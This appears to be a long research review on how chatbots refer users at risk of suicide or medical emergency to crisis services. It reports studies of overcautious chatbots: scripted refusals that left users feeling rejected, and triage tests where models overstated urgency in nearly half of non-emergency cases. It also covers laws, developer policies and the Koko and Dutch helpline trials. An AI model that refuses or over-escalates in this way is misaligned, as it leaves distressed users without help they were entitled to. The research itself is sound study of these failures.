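On a seven-point scale, people who got the blunt advice scored 2.75 for feeling their freedom was threatened, compared with 2.00 for those who got the polite advice. For anger, the scores were 2.45 and 1.73. People also found the blunt advice less persuasive, so wording affects how they take a chatbot's advice. But both scores for the blunt advice were below the midpoint, so on average people disagreed that the message had threatened or angered them.

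Participants in the experiment didn't have to give up a real meal. The hypothetical woman who was taken to a psychiatric ward has far more at stake when a chatbot tells her to call a hotline, so she might react much more strongly. She might also be frightened. Politer wording could make an order less irritating, but it wouldn't change what she thinks will happen if she calls.

Soft wording has drawbacks too. Cox and colleagues' participants often found the polite chatbot boring. The disabled woman in Tang and colleagues' interviews said that experienced users learn to recognize the boilerplate inside a gentle reply. She preferred a blunt refusal because then she at least knew what was going on.

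There is experimental evidence that chatbots can provoke reactance, but only over everyday choices. The nearest example involving a referral is the man who felt infantilized, and he mostly complained that the advice was obvious. No study has shown that a chatbot's referral makes someone more determined to avoid help.

### Feeling abandoned

A second explanation is that users feel the chatbot has dropped them, and their accounts support this more directly. Tang and colleagues' interviewees spoke of losing a friend and of having nobody who could help. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals and scripted 988 messages can leave distressed users feeling rejected and isolated, and that this may put them in danger. The paper is conceptual, so it gives a reason to look for this harm but doesn't measure how often it happens.

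A chatbot can give this impression without refusing anything. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. In separate messages, each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as a past attempt, a psychiatric hospital stay or hopelessness. The therapists assessed 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025.

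Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on, even as the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. For a client who disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first reply to 0.8% in the seventh.

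*New Sentio Research*, a summary by Sentio University, where several of the researchers work, describes the drop in invitations as withdrawal in response to disclosed risk. The study can't quite show that, because every message added another risk factor, so disclosures increased as the conversation got longer. The model may issue fewer invitations late in any long chat, whatever the user discloses.

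The study also did not measure how real users felt, and it tested a single model that is now old. The newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested usually asked about the user's safety, which keeps the conversation open, though it is not the same as inviting the user to talk.

Adding a warm phrase may not help. Sentio's *Original Research* (2025) analyzed 243 written accounts from American adults with ongoing mental health conditions who had used chatbots. Several participants found comforting lines such as "I'm here for you" hollow because no person was behind them, and some felt more isolated as a result. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study ranked honesty above warmth.

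Feeling abandoned by a chatbot might even make someone less willing to reach out to other people. One of the experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* described a student who has heard all their life that there is nobody to lean on. If that student finally asks a chatbot for support and doesn't get it, the expert said, the student learns never to reach out to anyone. A bad reply could plausibly do lasting damage in this way, but this is one expert's opinion about children, and no study has followed such a student to test it.

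### Feeling watched

A referral could also make people suspect that the chatbot, or the company behind it, is monitoring them. The man whom a chatbot sent to a doctor said he took its sudden change of tone to mean that he was no longer anonymous.

Many people are guarded with a chatbot before it refers them anywhere. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* (2026), Yoo, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 Americans diagnosed with depression while they tried Zenny, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants wanted advice that fitted their lives, but many worried that companies might use or sell what they typed. Some used private browsing or a second email address, or kept their questions vague to avoid revealing sensitive details.

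There is good evidence that people who fear exposure tell chatbots less, but very little evidence that referrals cause that fear. Yoo and colleagues used scenarios about things like setting goals and changing therapists, not suicidal crises, and their participants worried about data companies rather than police. Someone who already suspects that a chatbot reports its users might well take a sudden 988 message as confirmation, but only a few interview remarks support this.

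Guarded people are also more likely to get generic advice. Zenny told a woman with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, to stay active. Another participant was advised to look for a therapist on an insurer's website, but she knew from experience that such lists don't show which therapists are good. To avoid such mistakes, a chatbot needs to know something about people that they may not want to share. Still, one participant said they would trust a chatbot more if it first asked about their values and struggles, even if its advice was the same.

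### Seeming to side with the institution

The last explanation is that a referral shows whose side the chatbot is on. The user may have thought of it as an ally, or at least as an outsider. When it recommends the hospital or hotline that once harmed them, it can seem to be speaking for that service. This may be the most serious risk for people who distrust institutions, because they would then expect the same things of the chatbot as they do of the service.

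Several of Tang and colleagues' interviewees talked about whose side the chatbot was on. The man in the online conflict felt that ChatGPT should have been on his side. The woman who used it for spiritual guidance said that hard refusals sounded different from the rest of the system and sent a corporate message. In both cases, the chatbot seemed to have sided with its maker, not with a hospital or the police. The disabled woman distrusted 988, but she didn't say that the chatbot had become part of it.

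This explanation is therefore plausible for people like the invented woman, but nobody has tested it on them. None of these studies set out to recruit people whom police, hospitals or doctors had harmed.

### Is the referral to blame?

Someone may say less after a referral for reasons other than the referral itself. They may have said all they wanted to, or the chatbot may have stopped asking questions. Their distrust may also be older than the conversation. The disabled woman, for example, had learned to avoid 988 from her own contact with it, and a chatbot's referral merely reminded her of that experience.

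Tang and colleagues' study also mixes referrals with refusals. In some of their cases, a chatbot declined to be someone's romantic partner, write an angry letter or say where to find methamphetamine. People may have been hurt because they didn't get what they asked for. Their complaints may not apply to a chatbot that names a crisis line within an attentive reply, since it hasn't refused anything. To separate the effects of referral and refusal, researchers would need to give people the same referral with and without an invitation to keep talking.

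None of the users Tang and colleagues quote says they confided less afterward. When ChatGPT would not give the woman with the spiritual questions the guidance she wanted, she went to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and got at least some there. She lost trust in ChatGPT but went on disclosing. Switching may have been harmless for her, but someone in danger might keep switching until they find a chatbot that never suggests help.

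Only an experiment could settle whether the wording of a referral changes what people disclose. Searches of a preprint server and PubMed, an index of medical research, found no experiment that randomly assigned people to different chatbot referrals and measured what they later disclosed. AI companies could easily run one and may have done so without publishing the results.

Each of the closest studies lacks something essential to this question. Cox and colleagues randomly varied a chatbot's wording, but the chatbot gave advice about things like burgers and televisions. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial of a way to encourage people with severe suicidal thoughts to contact a helpline, but they ran it on the helpline's own website. Nepal and colleagues examined what chatbots do when a user declines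 help, but the users were simulated, so the study could not show whether real people would lose trust.

On this evidence, scripted referrals probably make some users trust chatbots less, at least for a while. It is unknown whether those users then disclose less, and the claim that referrals discourage people from seeking help in general rests almost entirely on expert opinion. The evidence is weakest for people with a history of coercion, who have the most reason to react badly.

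Designers can still act on the complaints, because most are about replies that ignored what the person had said or seemed to end the conversation. They can fix both faults and keep the referral. Removing the referral would be much riskier. It would spare some people an insult, but the man who lives near the crisis center would have had one less prompt to go there.

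## Deciding whether to refer and how urgently

A chatbot that decides to refer someone still has to judge how soon they need help. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of urgency that also work as a guide for replies. From most to least urgent, they are immediate assessment, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, assessment within a week, and self-care or an appointment the person already has. Someone who is grieving for a dog and sees a therapist on Thursday probably needs no new referral.

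Distrust doesn't reduce the danger. A man with chest pain who hates hospitals is as likely to be having a heart attack as one who doesn't mind them, and he may have waited longer to mention the pain.

### Grading suicide risk

Clinicians usually ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent, means and past attempts. The Columbia scale, a widely used set of screening questions, starts with whether the person has wished to be dead, then covers thoughts of killing oneself, a method, an intention to act, a worked-out plan and any past attempt. Risk is at the low end if the person has only wished to be dead, and at the high end if they intend to act or have made an attempt in the past three months.

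A chatbot can ask about the same things in ordinary words.

| What to find out | A plain question | Answers that raise the urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | Do you wish you weren't here, or are you thinking about killing yourself? | Thoughts of killing oneself, especially if they are getting stronger |
| Plan | Have you thought about how or when you would do it? | A method, a time, or preparations such as a note |
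| Intent | Do you think you might act on this tonight? | "Yes", or "I don't know if I can stop myself" |
| Means | Is what you would use close to you now? | It is within reach, above all if it is a gun |
| Past attempts | Have you ever tried to end your life, or started to? | An attempt, above all in recent months |

Five questions in a row would feel like an intake form, so it is better to ask one or two and respond to the answers. The chatbot needs to know whether the means are close, but not the details of the method. If someone might act tonight and has the means at hand, the chatbot should stop assessing the level of risk and treat the situation as an emergency.

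Researchers who asked some people about suicide and not others have found no sign that asking plants the idea, as designers sometimes worry it will. A bigger problem is that a distrustful user may know from experience which answers bring the police, and may avoid giving them. It helps if the chatbot explains why it is asking and, if it is true of that product, that it cannot send anyone to her.

The answers can guide what to do tonight, but they don't reliably predict who will die. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. Most people with several warning signs survive, and some people die after denying any suicidal thoughts. A chatbot should therefore never tell a user that she is "low risk" and say nothing more.

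### The woman with no plan

The woman in the invented example wishes she would not wake up and says she has no plan. Nothing in her message suggests that she intends to act, so the chatbot has time to talk with her. But she hasn't said whether she has ever attempted suicide, or whether something happened today that made her write. She may also have learned to say she has no plan since the police took her to the ward. The chatbot should take her at her word and give her a chance to say more.

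A first reply might be: "I'm glad you told me. You've ruled out hotlines, and I won't argue with that. If you change your mind, you can call or text 988. Has it been like this for a while, or did something happen? Do the thoughts ever go as far as killing yourself?"

That reply contains a referral, but it opens with what she said and ends with questions. It doesn't mention 911 or the emergency room, because nothing she has said calls for them. If she says this has been going on for months and has never gone further, she could reasonably see someone in the next week or so, and the chatbot can spend the conversation finding out whom she would be willing to see. If she says she has been saving pills and isn't sure about tonight, she needs help now.

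### The man with chest pain

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, and that he hates hospitals and isn't going to one. He may be having a heart attack, in which case every minute of delay can destroy heart muscle. Asking first what happened to him in hospitals would be kind, but dangerous because it could delay treatment.

The reply should begin with the emergency: "Call 911 now. Crushing chest pain can be a heart attack, and an ambulance crew can start treating you before you reach the hospital. Don't drive yourself. I know you hate hospitals, and you may have good reason to. You can tell the crew what went wrong before, ask someone to meet you there, and ask what each test is for. You can say no to anything you don't want. After you call, you can keep talking to me while you wait if that helps."

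Everything after the third sentence is meant to make the visit bearable without offering him a way to avoid it. He might prefer an urgent care clinic or an appointment tomorrow, but neither can treat a heart attack. The promise that he can say no is generally true in the United States for an adult who understands the decision, and he can usually also leave against medical advice. A chatbot could not make the same promise to someone a hospital might detain for psychiatric reasons.

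### How well chatbots judge urgency

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how well 15 chatbots could choose among their four levels. All but one came out between March 2025 and March 2026, so newer models may do better. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 112 fictional psychiatric cases, 28 at each level, and a psychiatrist checked them. A second model turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them. Each chatbot read one message and chose a level.

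The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence. It often explained that the person was getting much worse but wasn't actively suicidal or violent.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent. The chatbots overstated the urgency of 54% of routine cases, 80% of cases that could wait up to a week, and 48% of cases that needed care within 24 to 48 hours. The 48% is the most worrying figure for anyone afraid of being detained, because the only level above "24 to 48 hours" is "immediately". The chatbots therefore told nearly half of the people who could have waited a day or two to go at once.

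Some of these errors are matters of opinion. When 50 clinicians rated the same cases, pairs of clinicians agreed on a case only 63% of the time, and they agreed least about the middle levels. The chatbots were good at ranking cases by urgency, but mainly set the cutoffs between levels in the wrong places. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's cutoffs, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies, although they tested this only on new messages about the same cases.

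Real conversations are harder to assess than the test messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed to choose a level. The invented woman wrote a few sentences and didn't mention the police or the ward. The study didn't test whether chatbots notice what is missing and ask about it.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, made the opposite mistake. It underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in a separate test of 60 mostly medical cases, which Weilnhammer and colleagues cite for contrast. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, its 988 alerts appeared in some lower-risk cases but not in some higher-risk ones. Developers therefore can't assume that a chatbot that is overcautious about psychiatry will also be cautious about chest pain.

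### What each mistake costs

If a chatbot underestimates an emergency, the user may die. The danger is greater for someone who distrusts hospitals, because he is hoping for permission to wait. If the chatbot tells him to "see a doctor in the next day or two," he will probably stay home that night, whether or not he sees a doctor later. If his condition then worsens and a neighbor calls 911, he may end up with the police at his door after all.

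A chatbot that overrates the urgency sends people to the emergency room who could have chosen whom to see and when. In Pennsylvania, the emergency room is also where doctors decide whether to detain people, as the study of involuntary hospitalization showed. Even if she stays home, a user who was told to go to the emergency room over a bad week has less reason to believe the chatbot when the danger is real. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that excessive urgency may erode trust in this way, but they didn't measure it.

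A chatbot deciding whether to send someone to the emergency room should weigh the harm of missing an emergency against the harm of an unnecessary visit. If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad, the chatbot should send anyone whose chance of being in danger is above about 1%. If an unnecessary visit would be five times as bad as usual for a particular user, because their last one ended in detention, the threshold rises to almost 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the chance that someone with crushing chest pain is in danger is well above both thresholds, while the chance for someone with a long-standing wish not to wake up, but no plan or intent, may be below both.

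Hearing about a text line burdens the user much less than a trip to the emergency room, so the threshold for mentioning a text line should be much lower. A chatbot can mention outside help to almost everyone who has suicidal thoughts and still send very few of them to the hospital.

### The case for always referring

The strongest argument for a fixed rule is that a user may have disclosed suicidal thoughts only to the chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg did with ChatGPT. Patients conceal things, risk can change within hours, and neither clinicians nor chatbots can reliably predict who will die. If a chatbot wrongly withholds a referral because a user seems stable or irritated, nobody else can correct the mistake. An unnecessary referral usually causes some annoyance. With a rule that covers everyone, referrals do not depend on the chatbot's guess about a user's risk.

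NPR has seen nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's months-long conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. ChatGPT recommended 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it, so a referral alone may not be enough.

So Rottenberg's death supports connecting people with someone more than it supports repeating a hotline number. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to reach a person trained to assess suicide risk. Rottenberg was already seeing a therapist. Suggesting that she show that therapist one page of the conversation might have helped more than mentioning 988 again, but it is impossible to know.

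We can't tell from this case what would have happened without the chatbot. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but many people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. NPR also doesn't report that Rottenberg distrusted psychiatry, so we can learn little from her story about how to word a referral for someone who does. The news also rarely covers people who see a referral, call and recover.

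The argument justifies mentioning outside help whenever someone expresses suicidal thoughts, but not giving everyone the same help with the same urgency, since a uniform rule does nothing for someone who has stopped listening.

### What the law requires

Several states already require some chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content. When someone mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the company must show "a notification to the user that refers the user to crisis service providers", such as a hotline or text service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

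New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), similarly calls for reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and, "upon detection", for "a notification to the user that refers them to crisis service providers". Its examples are 988, a crisis text line and "other appropriate crisis services".

Two more laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is the most specific. It requires the chatbot to refer users to 988, with contact information and a link, or to a youth line if they are under 25. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the company's protocol must provide for "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices. Washington's law requires responses that refer users to appropriate crisis resources and also covers eating disorders, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*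 (2026).

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-year, though it names only eleven. All of the laws require reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis resources.

It isn't always clear which chatbots count as companions. California's definition depends on what a system can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over time, and Gluck notes that it may cover general-purpose assistants. Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue.

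Rules for minors go further. California's Adam's Law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the text allows them to offer the helpline connection instead. Once a company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable.

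The law lets a company skip notifying the parent when doing so could put the child in serious danger. This exception helps a teenager with a violent father only if the company knows about the violence, and a teenager who expects the company to notify their parents may never mention it.

Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's governor signed another law on minors on October 28. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not encourage minors, or users whose age the company hasn't checked, to avoid help from licensed professionals or appropriate adults. A chatbot that told a 16-year-old she was right to avoid the school counselor could break this law. Asking what worries her about the counselor should be safer, since she brought it up.

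Two other parts of the New York law could make it harder to help a distrustful teenager. The chatbot may ask questions about emotions only in direct response to what the user wrote. The law also bars it from using health or personal information that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If the teenager explained on Monday that police had hurt her brother, the chatbot could not take this into account on Wednesday and might send her to the service she had already ruled out.

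### What developers tell their models

Developers also write their own rules. OpenAI's main one is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for how models behave. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the early 2025 version listed "Support users in mental health discussions" as a user-level guideline, a default that users can change, so an adult talking through a divorce could ask ChatGPT to stop suggesting therapy. Users could not change the rule against encouraging self-harm.

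OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) is firmer about suicide. The company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which means 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom. The post makes no exception for people who have already refused help. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT may suggest a hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. A developer should therefore not assume from a correct first reply that the model will still assess the danger correctly an hour later.

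*Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, warns against a blanket rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Askell and Carlsmith argue that if Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule even when it didn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. This could affect its behavior in areas unrelated to mental health. The argument is about how training generalizes, and the constitution presents it as Anthropic's present understanding rather than as a finding about referrals.

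Anthropic's January 2026 constitution also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. A wish not to wake up is a sign of risk, so the invented woman could not turn the suggestions off this way. In tests with accounts representing teenagers, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back, which suggests that it applies this limit in practice.

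Anthropic has published a separate protocol for suicidal users, under which Claude should respond with empathy, remain supportive, refer them to trained people and encourage them to contact people they trust. Automated systems also look for signs of suicidal thoughts and show a banner with crisis services. The banner can appear when someone is asking how to help a friend or writing fiction about suicide, so some people who see it are in no danger.

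### How much room the rules leave

Together, these rules settle whether to refer a suicidal user but leave much of the wording open. None of the four state laws prescribes exact wording or requires a chatbot to mention 911 or the emergency room. California and New York let the company choose the crisis service. New York's section doesn't define an "appropriate" service, so a company that wanted to offer a line run by people who have been through a crisis would need legal advice first.

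The laws leave less freedom over timing. New York's phrase "upon detection" makes it risky to wait until the third or fourth reply, even if a user would listen better by then. But the laws don't require the referral to be in the first sentence, so the chatbot could respond to the invented woman's remark about hotlines before mentioning 988. In Oregon, it would also need to include a link.

If a banner shows the hotline number, the model's own reply can address what the user said. Lawyers would need to determine whether a banner alone satisfies each state's law. Users also may not distinguish the banner from the reply, so someone who has just written that she will never call a hotline may blame the chatbot for the number above its reply.

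California and New York law doesn't make clear whether a user who keeps talking about suicide must get the notification every time. A cautious company will probably repeat it, because missing a required referral can lead to a lawsuit, while an unwelcome one is unlikely to. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children and deception of adults. From July 2027, California companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many people used them. A company that looked only at that number could wrongly conclude that repeating referrals was helping users.

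The phrase "additional intervention" in Oregon's law gives companies their best opportunity to do something better than repeat a referral. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define the term. If a user's suicidal thoughts continue, a company could reasonably have its chatbot ask why they are unwilling to call, provided the company can show a clinical basis for asking.

None of these four laws requires a chatbot to refer the man with chest pain. Whether it tells him to call 911 depends on how its developer trained it.

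### When companies contact the police

A user who fears the police may care less about the referral than about what the company does with the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not currently referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. If a user threatened others, a small team of reviewers could ban the account, and could refer the case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

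The next month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a stricter approach for users under 18. If a minor had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, then the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. These policies can change quickly, so a developer should check the current version before including them in a reply.

Anthropic's protocol doesn't mention the police. It refers to internal procedures for safety concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another user, but doesn't specify what the company may do in response. A frightened user could read all of it and still not know whether anyone might come to her home.

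A chatbot should not promise that nobody will contact the police. If it can't call them itself, it can say so, and it can describe its company's current policy. It should be especially careful with a man who talks about both killing himself and hurting his wife. Under the policy OpenAI described in 2025, the company would not report his suicidal thoughts to the police, but it could report the threat against his wife.

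## Asking what stands in the way and answering it

Someone can need help within the week and have no intention of seeking it. Barrier reduction starts by asking why, which chatbots rarely do. Repeating the suggestion more firmly won't uncover the reason.

After naming a service, the chatbot asks how likely the person is to use it. If they have any doubt, the chatbot asks what would stop them, acknowledges the reason they give, and answers it in two or three true sentences.

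Suppose a man with a lump in his neck says he probably won't see a doctor, because the last one spent three minutes with him and told him to lose weight. The chatbot could say a visit like that would put many people off. It could also tell him he can ask for a different doctor, and that opening with "I've had a lump in my neck for six weeks" makes it harder for the doctor to spend the visit on his weight.

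The chatbot asked how likely the man was to go, so he could say no without defending himself. Without the acknowledgment, the advice about another doctor would sound like a rebuttal.

None of this should delay an ambulance for someone like the man with chest pain.

### The Koko trial

The best evidence for barrier reduction online comes from Koko, an app on which users, many of them teenagers, help each other see stressful situations differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a trial in which Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of the app. Software then picked out posts suggesting that someone was in danger of serious harm from themselves or an abuser, and human moderators judged the uncertain cases. This process flagged 1,580 users, 775 in the treatment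 group and 805 in the control group.

Everyone who was flagged saw a list of crisis services, and the control group then went back to using the app. Koko's bot asked the treatment group, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Anyone who didn't answer "very likely" got a menu of five common reasons for not using them, and tapping a reason opened a short message about it. For instance, people who said they feared the police read that crisis lines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases, a figure that a chatbot should check before repeating.

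Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services. The rest could choose more than one reason: 53.1% just wanted to chat, 42.5% did not want the police called, 30.7% thought their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals and 13.7% had no phone. Not wanting the police called was about twice as common as distrusting professionals, and a reply that only praised the counselors' training would not have addressed many of these people's concerns.

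Koko sent a follow-up question five hours later, and people typically answered about 11 hours after seeing the list. In the treatment group, 48.9% reported using a service, compared with 39.8% of controls, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. At that rate, Koko had to offer the extra questions to about 11 people for one more to report using a service.

That calculation covers only the 652 people (41.3%) who answered the follow-up. Across all 1,580 flagged users, 20.5% of the treatment group and 16.1% of the controls reported using a service, which raises the number needed to treat to 23. This figure is too high because it counts everyone who didn't answer as having used no service. The smaller figure is accurate only if the questions helped those people as much as they helped the people who answered. It may be too low, because users at high risk were slightly less likely to answer.

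The two groups answered at almost the same rate, so missing replies don't obviously explain the difference, but they could if different kinds of people didn't reply in each group. Even among those who answered, chance makes the size of the effect uncertain, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the number needed to treat anywhere between 6 and about 65.

The reports of use may also overstate how many people contacted a service. The bot asked whether people had tried any of the resources, and some may have said yes because they opened a link. Four in ten controls reported use, although few people normally call a number they are shown. Among users who had told Koko that it had misread their post and they weren't in crisis, 40.7% still reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these users really had been in crisis, but some people may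 also have over-reported their use. Only about 5% in each group named a suicide hotline, while 18.5% of the treatment group and 14.4% of controls named a text line.

People in the treatment group may have been more likely than the others to overstate their use of these services, because they were answering the same bot that had just encouraged them to try them. The whole effect was about 30 extra people saying yes, so even a little overstatement could account for part of it. Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, also co-founded Koko. The trial is still unusually useful because it randomly assigned people in distress and recorded what they said they did rather than what they thought of the app.

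It also suggests that people who give a doubtful answer often use a service anyway. In the treatment group, 43.3% of the people who had not been "very likely" to use a service later reported using one, compared with 69.0% of those who had been very likely. Nearly a third of the most willing people therefore did not report using a service that day.

### The Dutch helpline trial

Van der Burgt and colleagues took the idea from Koko and tested it on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, where visitors can take an anonymous test of how severe their suicidal thoughts are. They randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe scores and weren't already very likely to contact the helpline, and asked each of them why they might not want to talk to a counselor.

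Half then saw a page addressing the reason they had chosen. It contained friendly advice, a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counselors. The control group saw the helpline's usual general advice. At the end, everyone chose between a button that led to the helpline and one that left the site.

The tailored page did not get more people to click through to the helpline. Of those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group clicked through, compared with 35.7% of controls, a difference that could easily be chance. The page did increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline in the future. Both groups started at about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the tailored group rose to 2.78 while the controls rose to 2.55.

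Some of them may have called later, but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow anyone up. Also, 36.8% of the participants left before the end. The rate was higher in the tailored group (about 40%) than in the control group (about 34%), so the tailored page may have put some people off.

### Why the results differ

The two trials may conflict less than they seem to, since a small benefit would fit within both margins of error. They also measured different things. The Dutch researchers recorded immediate clicks, while Koko relied on people's own reports of what they had done over several hours.

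Koko's answers also differed from those on the Dutch pages. Koko mostly gave facts and admitted that each worry had some merit. The Dutch pages relied on encouragement and other people's stories, and all of them stressed the importance of talking. Someone who had just said they would rather solve the problem alone might have felt contradicted.

Koko had deliberately avoided that situation. When its team asked users why they had ignored crisis services, a common reason was that they weren't in danger and could handle it themselves. The team left this reason off the menu because it couldn't know that they were wrong, and contradicting them might have made them less willing to get help. Similar reasons were among the most common in the Dutch trial, where 31.2% of the tailored group thought their problems weren't serious enough and another 11.4% wanted to solve them alone. A few sentences on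 a screen may not do much to change either view.

The most interesting difference between the trials is how they treated their controls. The Dutch controls had to say how likely they were to make contact and then choose a reason for holding back, while Koko asked its controls nothing about their reluctance. If the questions themselves help, Koko measured that benefit, but the Dutch trial gave it to both groups and tested only the replies to people's reasons. That would explain why Koko found an effect and the Dutch trial did not.

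The evidence for this conjecture is thin. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch test go on to the page about contacting the helpline, but about a third of each group in the trial did. The questions may have helped, but these people had also volunteered for a study and had to press one of two buttons to finish. In the Koko trial, neither the reason people tapped nor the number of messages they opened predicted whether they used a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues accept that the question about likelihood may itself have had an effect.

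The figures don't show how much of the effect came from the menu and how much from the question. Suppose the question made no difference to the 21.8% who were very likely to use a service, so that 69% of such people in the control group used one anyway. Then about 32% of the reluctant people in the control group must have used one, compared with 43.3% of the reluctant people who saw the menu, which would be a good result for the menu. But if the question also prompted some of the willing people to act, the control group's rate among reluctant people must have been higher than 32%, and the menu made less difference.

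Designers should put more effort into asking what stands in the way than into writing persuasive copy. If the conjecture is wrong, the chatbot will still have learned what the person is afraid of, which it needs to know to answer them at all.

### Other attempts to get people to help

Social media companies have the same problem as chatbot developers, because a search for a word like "suicide" often brings up a hotline automatically. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, ran a randomized trial of a different approach, a single-session intervention embedded in social media. This is a structured program designed to help in one sitting, in case the person never comes back. It is sensible for a chatbot to assume that the person may not come back, too.

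The trial is not a fully independent check on Koko's trial, because Morris worked on both. Programs also usually do more than ask about barriers and respond to the answer, so comparing a whole program with a hotline number can't show how much the question contributes.

Single sessions generally have a good record. Northwestern University's *single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025) describes an overview of 24 reviews covering 415 trials, in which 83% of the reviews reported a benefit for at least one outcome. Those outcomes ranged from anxiety and eating problems to starting treatment, so the 83% doesn't measure how often one session gets people to use a service.

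*Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors* (Bora, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomized trials. Of the 26 that tried to change whether people intended to seek help, 19 succeeded (73%), compared with 16 of the 29 that tried to change whether people sought it (55%). Success here means only a statistically significant result, so a large trial with a tiny effect counts as a success and a small trial with a promising one may not. Even so, the gap is a reason to be wary of any test that measures only whether users say they would call.

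Bora and colleagues conclude that no method worked for everyone, and that results depended on matching the method to people's main barrier. One trial they describe is fairly close to barrier reduction. It offered 841 military service members and veterans who were at risk of suicide and not in treatment a single phone session about the beliefs and practical problems that kept them away. A month later, their odds of having started treatment were about 2.5 times the comparison group's. After a year the ratio had fallen to about 1.4, perhaps because some of the comparison group had found treatment by then.

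That session was with a person, and many of the programs that changed behavior also gave practical help, such as booking appointments or guiding people through a referral. A chatbot that fully answers someone's worry but leaves them to find a clinic, get through to it and wait six weeks has dealt with only part of what stands in the way.

### Borrowing from motivational interviewing

Several of the successful programs used motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed from Miller's work with problem drinkers. It is based on the assumption that people who resist change usually also have reasons to want it. If the counselor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it. So the counselor tries to get the client to voice both sides, and pays most attention to the client's reasons for changing.

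Four of its habits suit a chatbot. One is to ask permission before giving advice, as in "Would it be all right if I told you how that works?" If the person says no, the chatbot should leave out the explanation. Where the law requires a chatbot to mention a crisis service, it should do so without asking, and ask permission only to say more.

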